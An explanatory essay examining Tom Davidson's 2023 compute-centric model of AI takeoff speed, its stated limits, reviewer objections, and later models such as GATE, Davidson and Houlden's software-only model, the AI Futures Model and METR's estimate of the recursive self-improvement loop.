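Davidson puts the probability of a software-only singularity at about 65%. He expects it to be temporary because returns get worse as software approaches its limits, and his median guess is that it would last for 2 to 3 orders of magnitude. In three-quarters of his samples, before he rejects any, r starts above 1, but it falls from there.

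Over a single year, whether r exceeds 1 matters less than the word "singularity" suggests. With an r of 0.8, progress slows from the start, but software still improves about 100-fold in the first twelve months. The length of the first doubling matters at least as much. In the simulation, Davidson assumes that software relevant to AGI had been doubling every 2.5 years rather than every year. With a tenfold increase in research effort, the first doubling would then take three months, and a 1,000-fold improvement would take about 17 months if r were 1.25. He expects research effort to increase more than tenfold, but the forecast of less than a year is sensitive to this assumption.

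**More chips.** The supply of computation would probably be growing quickly as well. Years before AGI, AI should be able to do a large part of hardware research, and it might also raise the output of chip factories and help build new ones. If physical computation grows at a steady rate g and r is below 1, software growth settles at

r × g / (1 − r).

With an r of 0.8, software grows four times as fast as the stock of chips. If the stock doubled every year, software would double every three months. Rapid software progress can therefore continue without a singularity, but only while the stock of chips keeps growing. That growth could slow if new chip designs have become much harder to find by then, or if physical experiments take too long. AGI might also arrive before earlier AI systems have had time to improve chip production.

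Two delays could slow the step from AGI to superintelligence. Building a more capable system, unlike running more or faster copies of an AGI, takes a new training run, which can last months, and researchers may first have to wait for expensive experiments. The equation for A includes neither delay. It also doesn't specify what level of software counts as superintelligence, so Davidson has to judge how much improvement would be enough. As a rough comparison, his best guess is that AI needs 4 OOMs of effective compute to go from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, so another 2 or 3 could plausibly take it well past human ability.

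Finally, there might be too few AGIs at first to speed up research very much. If training AGI takes less than about 1e28 FLOP, the chips that trained the first one could run only about 100,000 copies or fewer. Lower training requirements would tend to shorten the takeoff before AGI, but they could lengthen the step from AGI to superintelligence. Davidson still expects that step to take less than a year in most cases.

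## Limits the author stated and the first criticisms

In the June 2023 text, Davidson listed the main simplifications his forecasts depend on and, for most of them, said which way correcting them would move the result.

| What the simulation assumes | Effect of correcting it |
|---|---|
| Organisations use AI as soon as it can do a task | Later AGI and slower takeoff, unless delays shrink as AI improves |
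| Workers move at once to tasks AI can't do | Later AGI |
| Only computation and algorithms improve AI | Slower if data is hard to obtain, faster if it's easy |
| Progress is smooth | Faster takeoff if AI improves in jumps |
| Investment follows a preset schedule | Davidson gives no direction |

Davidson doesn't expect long delays in AI research or chipmaking, because neither deals with customers who might distrust AI and both face less regulation. If weak AI spreads slowly elsewhere, it contributes less to progress and AGI comes later. But if employers adopt strong AI much faster than weak AI, the effects of the two arrive closer together. The definition of "readily" captures part of this by allowing every task the same year of preparation, but it doesn't account for the possibility that better AI shortens the delays.

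AI labs may also prefer to keep their best systems for their own research. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson suggests that they would prefer this until AI-run research stopped being worthwhile. They might then release superhuman systems into the economy all at once.

Data is probably the most serious omission. Under the Chinchilla results, a developer who uses 1,000 times as much computation should train on about 32 times as much data. In the eight-year toy model, physical computation grows about 1,000-fold and better algorithms supply the remaining factor of ten. Training data would therefore have to double every year and a half. Davidson acknowledges that high-quality data is growing far more slowly. He suggests that a fuller framework would let developers cross the gap with either more computation or better data and training environments (the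 settings in which AI learns by trial and error). His Forethought staff profile, *Tom Davidson*, lists a later article whose title includes the claim that data bottlenecks "won't prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)".

The investment schedule could be wrong because AI companies might create a lot of value but capture little of it as revenue. They might then be unable to pay for training runs costing much more than $5 billion, even after investors understood what AI could do. A preset schedule can't represent this, because the simulation doesn't model decisions about whether an investment is worthwhile.

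The simulation also can't estimate when AI will reach many of the milestones that matter most for safety, such as understanding its own situation or surpassing people at deception, although it can estimate when AI could add $10 trillion a year to world output.

### The case for a faster takeoff

Davidson sets out the strongest arguments he could find on each side of his forecast. For a faster takeoff, he starts with data on brain size and IQ, which he calls the only evidence of how ability scales within the human range. Taken alone, these data suggest a gap of about one order of magnitude. Spending on AI was also low enough in 2023 to rise 10- to 100-fold very quickly.

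AI might also help with research more than Davidson expects. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives a probability of about 30% that AI research will be running more than 1.8 times as fast by the 20% mark, and about 15% that it will be running less than 1.3 times as fast. Davidson thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and could grow 100-fold. At that rate, effective compute would grow by four orders of magnitude in two years.

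Davidson also has a simpler model that places all ability on a single scale and gives a takeoff of only six months to two years. He points out that this model leaves out the likelihood that AI will surpass people at some tasks long before others.

He marks his argument about the milestones as "very important." He expects AI capable of giving a clear warning of danger to arrive after the 20% mark, and AI capable of killing everyone to arrive before the 100% mark, so the period that matters for safety would be shorter than takeoff as he measures it. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* puts the dangerous level above 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably above 85%.

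In the rough year-by-year calculation for the best-guess run, takeoff lasts 4.8 years. Measuring only up to 85% shortens this by about two months, because AI takes over the last tasks so quickly, while measuring only up to 60% shortens it by 14 months. Measuring from 40% shortens it by two years. A late warning therefore probably shortens the period more than an early danger does. Real warnings may come even later, since people have to deploy a system before it can cause an alarming incident. Davidson gave a 15% probability that AI would be able to disempower humanity before its actual economic impact reached $3 trillion a year.

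### The case for a slower takeoff

The argument for a wide gap is that some work suits AI unusually well. AI does best when it has many examples to learn from, when checking an answer is easier than finding one, and when mistakes do little harm. It also has an advantage in tasks that depend on memory or constant attention. If such tasks make up a fifth of paid cognitive work, AI could reach the 20% mark with methods that are little use for the rest.

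Progress could also be slower than the simulation assumes. Chip factories are hard to expand because their supply chains are complex, and new researchers take years to become useful. Hardware may be approaching its limits, and Davidson notes that software progress partly depends on hardware progress. Governments and companies might deliberately slow down once AI becomes more worrying.

The history of game-playing programs is harder to reconcile with a short takeoff. AI Impacts found that they took decades to cross the range of human ability in chess, Go and draughts. Davidson expects AI to cross the human range in most paid cognitive work in less than ten years, so he needs to explain the difference.

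He offers several possible explanations. Programs built on hand-written rules improved more slowly than machine learning does, investment in them grew more slowly, and they didn't help with their own development. The range also includes amateurs, while his question concerns only paid workers. The gap might be narrower in the economy than in games because jobs are hard to partly automate. Or the objection might be right, in which case the gap is at the high end of his estimates and AGI is very hard to train.

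A rough calculation suggests that the objection is weaker than it looks, but not negligible. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows by about 4 OOMs in twenty years. Davidson's best guess for the economy is also 4 OOMs, but he expects human investment alone to cover that in eight years. A process that took decades in chess could therefore take years in the economy. However, this calculation leaves out better algorithms. If they contributed as much as hardware, programs needed 8 OOMs to cross the range of skill in chess alone, which equals Davidson's highest estimate for the whole economy. The strength of the objection then depends heavily on how much of that range of skill lies between paid players. Davidson called the question "a very important topic for further investigation".

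### Objections that a different input can answer

Some early critics disagreed with Davidson's parameter values rather than his equations, and anyone can test those objections by rerunning the playground with different values. In *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff*, niplav (2024) considers a three-year takeoff already fast but thinks takeoff might be much faster. One reason is disagreement with the model's assumption that a human brain performs 1e15 FLOP per second.

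*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* also casts doubt on comparisons with the brain. (The comments are unsigned, although the reviewer agreed to be named.) Artificial networks are faster and less noisy than brains, and they learn differently. The reviewer thought they might need only 1% as many connections to match a brain, which would put the AI of the time within a factor of ten of the necessary size.

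A user would represent this view by lowering the AGI training requirement, as Davidson did in his second Monte Carlo analysis. The disagreement is large, but it's about the value of an existing input to the simulation.

The same is true of doubts about whether adding researchers speeds up research. With the best-guess settings, lowering the exponent in the penalty for parallel research from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by about five years. An exponent of 0.1 is very pessimistic, since ten times as much effort would then increase effective research by only 26%.

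The reviewer also criticised Davidson for ranking the inputs by changing one at a time, which could miss an input that matters mainly when another has an unusual value. The reviewer proposed averaging each input's effect over the possible values of all the others, and testing inputs in pairs. In the June text, Davidson still varies the inputs one at a time.

### Whether one number can represent ability

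Changing the model's inputs doesn't help if its equations are wrong. The most basic equation treats every improvement in algorithms as equivalent to more computation. The reviewer's counterexample was chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* compares the difference this makes to the difference between quick intuition and deliberate thinking, and argues that ordinary measures of algorithmic efficiency can't capture it. The reviewer "wouldn't be shocked" if some such trick led to AGI within a few years.

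The model uses a single value for the level of software, but that level can depend on the task being measured. A new method might help as much as a 1,000-fold increase in computation in mathematics, but only as much as a doubling in project management. A single value can work as an average if progress comes from many small improvements that help with different tasks, but it works poorly if a few large improvements each help with only some tasks. Reasoning models look more like a large improvement of this uneven kind, since their clearest gains were in maths and programming.

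Even when a single scale works, multiplying software by hardware may be the wrong way to combine them. The reviewer's comparison of LSTMs and transformers implies that a better design can help more in larger training runs. The reviewer noted that algorithms would then appear to improve faster on harder tasks, and found this pattern in two studies of algorithmic progress, though not in all of the studies' data.

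With the reviewer's exponent of 1.18, each tenfold increase in physical computation counts as a 15-fold increase. One such change of design before takeoff would shorten the toy model's 7.5 years to about 6.5, and three would shorten them to between four and five, in both cases without any help from AI. This is one of the strongest structural objections because it leaves the rest of the framework in place and still changes the answer substantially. Its weakness is that it extrapolates a pattern from small models trained on speech recordings to training runs many orders of magnitude larger.

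People who expected a sudden takeoff had a different reason to doubt the framework. Davidson thinks Yudkowsky's view draws heavily on the transition from chimpanzees to humans. He discussed this with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Human and chimpanzee brains are similar, but only humans have built cities and rockets. If a small change in brain design made that difference, a small change in AI might have a similarly large effect. A common reply is that evolution never selected chimpanzees for engineering, so we can't infer much about what their brains could have done from the fact that they don't build things like these.

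A thought experiment is meant to avoid that reply. In it, evolution selects only for speed and produces cheetahs and falcons, then accidentally produces humans, who run slowly but invent cars and rockets. Here evolution was selecting for the right thing all along, and the winning design still appeared suddenly. Davidson thought such evidence was two to three times as likely in a world where a new technique could improve AI by orders of magnitude within months. That would raise a prior probability of 2% to between 4% and 6%. He gave the argument little weight because this evolution is imaginary, it would be only one example, and AI research involves much more than a single enormous training run. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he ends up with a probability of about 6% for a large jump near human level.

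Davidson's reply addresses how likely a new paradigm is, but the simulation still can't represent one properly. Someone could discover a much better approach at any time and at any level of computation, and it might make every task easier at once. Davidson allows for such jumps by adjusting his probabilities by hand after running the simulation.

### How later tasks affect earlier ones in the model

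A less visible problem is the curve that converts training computation into automation. Users choose the computation for 100% of tasks and the gap down to 20%. The code then calculates every other level from those two numbers. This example makes AGI 1,000 times harder to train but leaves the requirement for the 20% system unchanged:

| Tasks AI can perform | AGI at 1e36 FLOP, gap of 4 OOMs | AGI at 1e39 FLOP, gap of 7 OOMs |
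|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7e30 | 3.2e29 |
| 10% | 1.4e31 | 3.2e30 |
| 20% | 1e32 | 1e32 |
| 50% | 5.2e33 | 1e35 |
| 100% | 1e36 | 1e39 |

A user might make this change after concluding that the hardest jobs need far more training by trial and error. That conclusion doesn't apply to easy tasks, but the curve still makes the first 5% about 12 times easier to reach. Wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier, and investment rises sooner.

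Reducing the gap also has a strange result. Suppose a user believes that some new trick will take AI from 20% to 100% almost immediately, and so sets the gap to nearly zero. This delays wake-up by about three years, even though the trick hasn't been invented yet and early AI is the same as before.

Davidson defends the curve by arguing that if tasks above 20% are close together in difficulty, tasks below 20% probably are too. This is reasonable for someone who is unsure how widely tasks vary in general, but not for someone who has evidence about only the hardest ones. Fixing the low end of the curve relative to the 20% requirement removes the effect. In the example with AGI at 1e39 FLOP, takeoff then lasts 11 years instead of 8.6, so the shape of the curve can matter as much as many of the inputs.

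Davidson's claim that a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner has a related weakness. It holds if only the gap widens, but it may fail if the cause also changes other inputs. For example, whatever makes the hardest tasks difficult to automate might also make AI a poorer replacement for people in research. If a user widens the gap to 7 OOMs, lowers rho for research from −0.5 to −1.25 and turns off the tradeoff between training and thinking time, takeoff is slower and AGI comes later.

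### Whether delays prevent runaway growth

Davidson allows for the difficulty of reorganising work by using a smaller gap. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer accepted that a delay and a smaller gap each shorten takeoff, but argued that they can produce very different paths. In a software-only singularity, progress accelerates without limit, which can't happen if every improvement takes some minimum time to put into use. The reviewer therefore asked Davidson either to argue that such delays shrink towards zero near AGI or to include them in the simulation.

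The objection is mathematically correct, but a short delay has only a limited effect on the forecast. With returns to software research of 1.25 and a first doubling of one month, software doubles ten times, a 1,000-fold improvement, in about six months. If researchers also had to wait a month before they could use each doubling, the same improvement would take about 16 months. There would be no singularity, because software could never double faster than once a month. A six-month delay per doubling would matter much more, since ten doublings would then take more than five years.

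### Testing the equations against the past

The reviewer compared the project to trying to forecast the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity, aircraft or computers. The comparison was partly a compliment, because even a wrong forecast would give people something definite to criticise and compare with events. But the reviewer wanted Davidson to test the model where he could. The reviewer suggested starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years, and finding its earliest surprising predictions, perhaps for around 2027, to check when the time came.

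The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a similar reason for forming a view about takeoff. People can trust the view more if its predictions about the years before AGI turn out to be correct, and revise it if they don't.

A test from 2012 would be weaker than it sounds, because Davidson fitted the returns to research to past trends. His growth equations therefore reproduce those trends whenever research spending grows at its usual rate, and simply extending the trends would give nearly the same answer. The two methods differ only when research speeds up a great deal, as it does in takeoff, and the historical data barely cover such periods. The same limit applies to comparisons made possible since 2023. Algorithms and training runs improved faster than Davidson assumed, which is evidence against his inputs but little evidence of whether his equations hold once AI does much of the research.

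### What changed between January and June

Davidson's own probabilities for takeoff in the economy barely moved between the January announcement and the final version:

| Length of takeoff | January 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 10% under 3 months | 10% under 0.3 years, or about 3.6 months |
| About a year | 25% under 1 year | 20% under 0.8 years |
| Median | 3 years | 3 years |
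| Long | 80% under 10 years | 80% under 10 years |

The June figures also cover more extreme outcomes, with a 3% chance of a takeoff shorter than about five weeks and a 10% chance of one longer than 20 years. An earlier version of the summary gave 1 to 12 months for the step from AGI to superintelligence, while the final version gives less than a year, with no minimum. The year for weighting tasks changed from 2022 to 2020.

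Several differences match the reviewer's requests, though the reviewer's comments are undated and Davidson may have planned some of the changes anyway. The reviewer wanted Moravec's picture of rising water near the start, and the June summary includes it. The reviewer also thought it could be important to model computation for experiments and to allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work, and the final model does both. The reviewer objected strongly to turning off the tradeoff between training and thinking time, having calculated that it might reduce training by up to about 3 orders of magnitude. The June text allows for a similar reduction.

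The author didn't adopt the reviewer's suggestion to start takeoff at wake-up by default, so readers still have to track two thresholds, 6% and 20%. The June version still multiplies software by hardware, assumes no delay in deploying AI, and puts the gap at about 4 orders of magnitude.

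## Later models that kept or replaced its parts

Most later models still multiply software by hardware to get effective compute, but they replace much of the rest of Davidson's model. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes his simulation as a combination of Bio Anchors and earlier economic models of automation, such as one by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In 2025 Epoch AI developed the economic half, while Davidson and others focused on modeling AI research.

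### GATE and the planner that replaced wake-up

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) keeps the 2023 model's effective compute, semi-endogenous model of research, CES function for tasks, and tradeoff between training and thinking time. Its technical paper assumes that one or two orders of magnitude of extra thinking can replace about one order of magnitude of training, up to a limit.

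The biggest change is to investment. GATE replaces Davidson's preset schedule with a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who controls all the world's resources. The planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research to give a typical household the most valuable consumption over time. Using a planner meant that Epoch AI did not have to guess how the markets for chips and AI will work.

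In the standard version, the planner knows in advance how much compute automation will take, so nobody has to wake up. What stops the planner from building decades' worth of chips at once is an adjustment cost. The equation in Epoch AI's documentation simplifies to

cost of expansion ÷ normal cost = ((1 + x)^χ − 1) / (χx),

where χ (chi) sets how steeply costs rise. If the adjustment time is one year, x is the amount of computation added in a year, as a multiple of what the world already has. With a χ of 2, adding as much again costs 1.5 times the normal price, and adding nine times as much costs 5.5 times. With a χ of 3, the same expansions cost 2.3 and 37 times the normal price. (These values are examples, not GATE's defaults.) Davidson had to guess that chip production would grow 22% a year. In GATE the growth rate is a result, because the planner expands only as fast as it is worthwhile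 to.

Epoch AI reports that in its GATE model, investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its share in early 2025. Davidson had capped this share at 10%, and his simulations usually reached AGI before hitting the cap. GATE's planner chooses to exceed 10% before AI produces much of value. World output then grows at 2 to 20 times its usual 3% a year. Even with modest returns to research, AI in the model can do most tasks within two decades.

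These results depend on the planner's foresight. With the default settings, GATE's planner immediately invests 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, in AI. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and recommends reading the results qualitatively. Investors in Davidson's model overlook AI's potential until it can do 6% of tasks, while GATE's planner acts on it from the first day. Real investors have done neither. One optional component makes the planner uncertain about how much compute automation needs, which lowers early investment. Another lowers research spending because some of the benefits go to competitors.

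GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034, according to the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027. It gives 2040 for Davidson's model with its original settings, but the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms. GATE's date is therefore earlier than that of Davidson's model only when the latter uses its original settings.

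A likely reason is that AI helps with research less directly in GATE. In its equations, the input to research is money, so AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer. In Davidson's model, AI does research tasks itself and can do them earlier than most other work.

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reviewed GATE for Epoch AI. He thought it handled the step from AI income to new chip factories better than Davidson's model. But he thought its assumptions about the hardest questions in takeoff amounted to ignoring superhuman performance, and its most aggressive scenario was slower than his own median. He wasn't sure how GATE treated falling returns near the limits of software, though its equations do include them. His other doubts seem justified, since the research equations have no term for how fast or capable the AI researchers are.

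### Forethought's model of software alone

Davidson's next model, developed with Houlden, leaves out the economy, chip production and hardware research. It starts when AI takes over all AI research, holds the supply of compute constant and calculates how far software could improve from there. Davidson and Houlden expect compute to keep growing, so they regard the assumption of constant compute as conservative. Isolating the software loop lets them model the period after full automation more carefully than the 2023 simulation did.

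At the start, AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies the thinking that goes into research by 900, but copies duplicate each other's work and share a fixed amount of compute for experiments. With the paper's median values, the extra copies speed up software progress 2.8 times and the faster thinking 5.5 times, or 15 times in total. Davidson and Houlden reduce this estimate to 8 times, with a range of 2 to 32, because weaker AI might already have found the easier improvements.

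Whether progress then accelerates depends on the returns to software research, r. The estimate starts from computer vision and goes through five adjustments:

| Consideration | r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Techniques such as fine-tuning improve models after the main training | 4 |
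| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines on which to find easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The final 2025 estimate of r has a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In 2023 Davidson used a median of 1.25 and a range of 0.8 to 5. The 2023 figure covers only training efficiency and applies at the start of the simulation, after which r falls. The 2025 figure also counts gains in capability and applies when AI takes over research. Because the two medians measure different things, and the 2025 estimate was 1.7 before the last adjustment, their closeness is weak evidence that either is right.

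The adjustments are also large compared with the gap between the estimated r of 1.2 and the threshold of 1. Removing the adjustment for techniques applied after training lowers r to about 0.8, so progress slows from the start, while removing the one for larger machines raises r to about 2.1. In the new model, the probability that r exceeds 1 is about 60%, whereas three-quarters of the values Davidson sampled in 2023 were above 1.

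At the median values, the initial speed-up matters more than r. Each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and r falls below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits. But a year at eight times the usual pace produces eight years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so this equals four years of overall AI progress.

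They estimate a 60% chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year or less, and a 20% chance of fitting in ten years of progress. Three years of recent progress amounts to a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. They expect such an increase to take AI well beyond the best people in many fields, which fits Davidson's earlier guess that superintelligence would follow AGI within a year. They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year unless AI discovers a new paradigm.

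The model can't replace the 2023 estimate of takeoff because its main version starts at the point where that takeoff ends. It combines thinking and experiments in a Cobb-Douglas function, so a fixed supply of compute slows research but doesn't cap its speed.

### Milestones in coding and research

Davidson and Houlden estimated a 20% chance that software would improve faster than in AI 2027's median forecast. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the models behind that forecast with a single simulation that anyone can run online, like Davidson's playground.

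The project places Davidson's model in a tradition that goes back to Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted AGI by comparing computers with the brain. It considers the tradition's record surprisingly good, and says it simulates the growth of training compute as these models do. But it thinks benchmark trends now provide better evidence than the brain about how much compute AGI needs.

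The simulation uses METR's time horizon as its benchmark, which measures how long a coding task AI can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. It relates past horizons to effective compute, extends the trend and assumes that AI can do all of a company's coding once it reaches a certain horizon. The effective compute at that point replaces Davidson's 1e36 FLOP. Before then, AI does a growing share of coding tasks, and a CES function combines its work with people's.

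Milestones based on what AI can do replace shares of the economy:

- An Automated Coder can replace an AI company's entire coding staff using 5% of its compute.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researcher's "research taste", which means skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results.
- A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI at least matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. In practice, it could automate 95% of American remote jobs after three months of preparation.
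- An artificial superintelligence is as far above the best people as they are above the median professional, and then as far again.

The third milestone is closest to Davidson's 100%, though it covers only remote jobs. The simulation converts research ability into general ability very roughly, so its results for the first two milestones are more reliable than its results for the third.

**Research taste.** Once AI has automated coding, the supply of compute for experiments limits how much more code can help. Further acceleration comes mainly from choosing better experiments. Research can keep accelerating through taste alone if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With median inputs it can't, because each doubling of AI's boost to research takes 20% longer than the last. That corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the formula Davidson used for software,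 which is less favourable than Forethought's 1.2, though the comparison is loose because it excludes coding and growth in compute. Doublings do get shorter in 38% of the simulations.

With the inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, the simulation gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the Automated Coder, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast. His main reasons include AI's help with hardware research, chip production and the rest of the economy, which Davidson's model covered but this simulation leaves out.

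The new model also predicts a later date for the superhuman coder, a stricter milestone from AI 2027. With median inputs, the date moves from January 2027 to December 2031. The old model implicitly assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, and it left out compute for experiments. Davidson's 2023 model already included both the rising difficulty and the experiment compute. Adding these two factors and reducing AI's assumed help before full automation accounts for about three of the five years. In January 2026 the project corrected its published comparison, which moved the milestone slightly later and made the predicted takeoff a little slower.

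The dates depend heavily on the shape of the horizon trend. The project prefers a curve that eventually rises to infinity, on the grounds that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. With a steady exponential, Daniel Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder moves five years later, to 2034. If horizons double every four months, as they recently have, even a steady exponential gives 2030. Kokotajlo is also unsure whether automating coding requires a horizon of a month or a hundred years.

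In February 2026, METR built a simpler model to test how much the complexity matters, and found the project's conclusions "fairly robust to simplifications". The conclusions could still be wrong if both models share an error. METR's two main uncertainties are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can do. Davidson tried to solve the second problem with the effective FLOP gap.

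### The four models compared

| | Full Takeoff Model (2023) | GATE (2025) | Davidson and Houlden (2025) | AI Futures Model (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Preset growth that speeds up at wake-up | A planner chooses it, subject to adjustment costs | Compute stays constant | Preset growth in a leading company's compute and staff |
| Capability measure | Effective compute, adjusted for thinking time | Effective compute, adjusted for thinking time | Software, counted as equivalent copies of AI | Effective compute, linked to time horizons and research taste |
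| Automation | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 0% to 100% of tasks in the economy | All AI research from the start | Coding, then choice of experiments |
| Main bottlenecks | Human tasks, capital, experiments | Human tasks, chip expansion, capital | Experiments, limits of software | Experiments, ideas getting harder to find |
| Headline output | Median takeoff of about 3 years | Compute investment may pass 10% of world output | 60% chance of 3 years' progress in one | Superhuman coder in December 2031 |

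Only the 2023 model outputs a takeoff speed in Davidson's sense, so the later models can't directly show whether its three-year estimate was too short or too long.

### The strength of the feedback loop in 2026

In all four models, better AI leads to further improvements in AI, but the modellers had little direct evidence of how strong this effect is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, offers a way to estimate it. They multiply three factors:

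strength of the loop = (progress in algorithms per unit of research) × (research gained from more capable AI) × (capability gained from better algorithms).

If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. If it is below 1, each round of improvement produces a smaller one.

The first factor is essentially Davidson's r. Cunningham and his co-authors put it at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research both roughly triple each year. The third factor comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points.

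With these values, the loop sustains itself if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive. For example, a 10% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.6 points. At 15% per point, that raises research effort by about 10%, which is enough to improve algorithms by another 10%.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, so a 10% improvement in algorithms would raise research effort by only 5% or 6%. The fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points is 4% per point.

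This makes a self-sustaining loop unlikely over the period as a whole, but the 9% gain per point is an average, and the gain appears to be rising. If the entire fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points gave a 19% gain.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Repeating the calculation with other estimates of algorithmic progress that the paper cites, and with research still tripling each year, gives these results:

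| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Progress per unit of research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold, the paper's choice | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate covers all kinds of algorithmic progress, not only progress in the main phase of training. If it's right, even 9% a point would be enough. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that AI has become more useful to researchers, but it also means that a given amount of progress now takes more research, which would raise the threshold.

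A loop below the threshold would not rule out a fast takeoff, because the calculation holds compute constant. In Davidson's simulation, AI also helps pay for chips and design them. In April 2026 he and three co-authors published a general condition for models with several such loops. They use a matrix to record how strongly each stock, such as algorithms, training compute or data, speeds up the growth of every other. Growth accelerates by itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, is above 1. Cunningham and his co-authors haven't yet estimated this version, which requires five more quantities, including how much economic output rises as AI improves.

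They also describe ways in which a strong loop could fade. If training depends on two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them, making that process 1,000 times cheaper would only halve the total cost. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other. Progress could also stall without more compute. Gundlach and colleagues, whom the paper cites, estimate that algorithms for the main phase of training improve 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some past gains may therefore have depended on larger machines, a possibility a reviewer had raised about Davidson's 2023 model.

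Finally, the loop needs AI to improve only at AI research, and much of that research produces results that can be checked quickly. AI could improve rapidly at programming and mathematics while remaining much weaker at work whose quality is harder to judge. AI research might then accelerate by itself long before AI could do every task in the economy.
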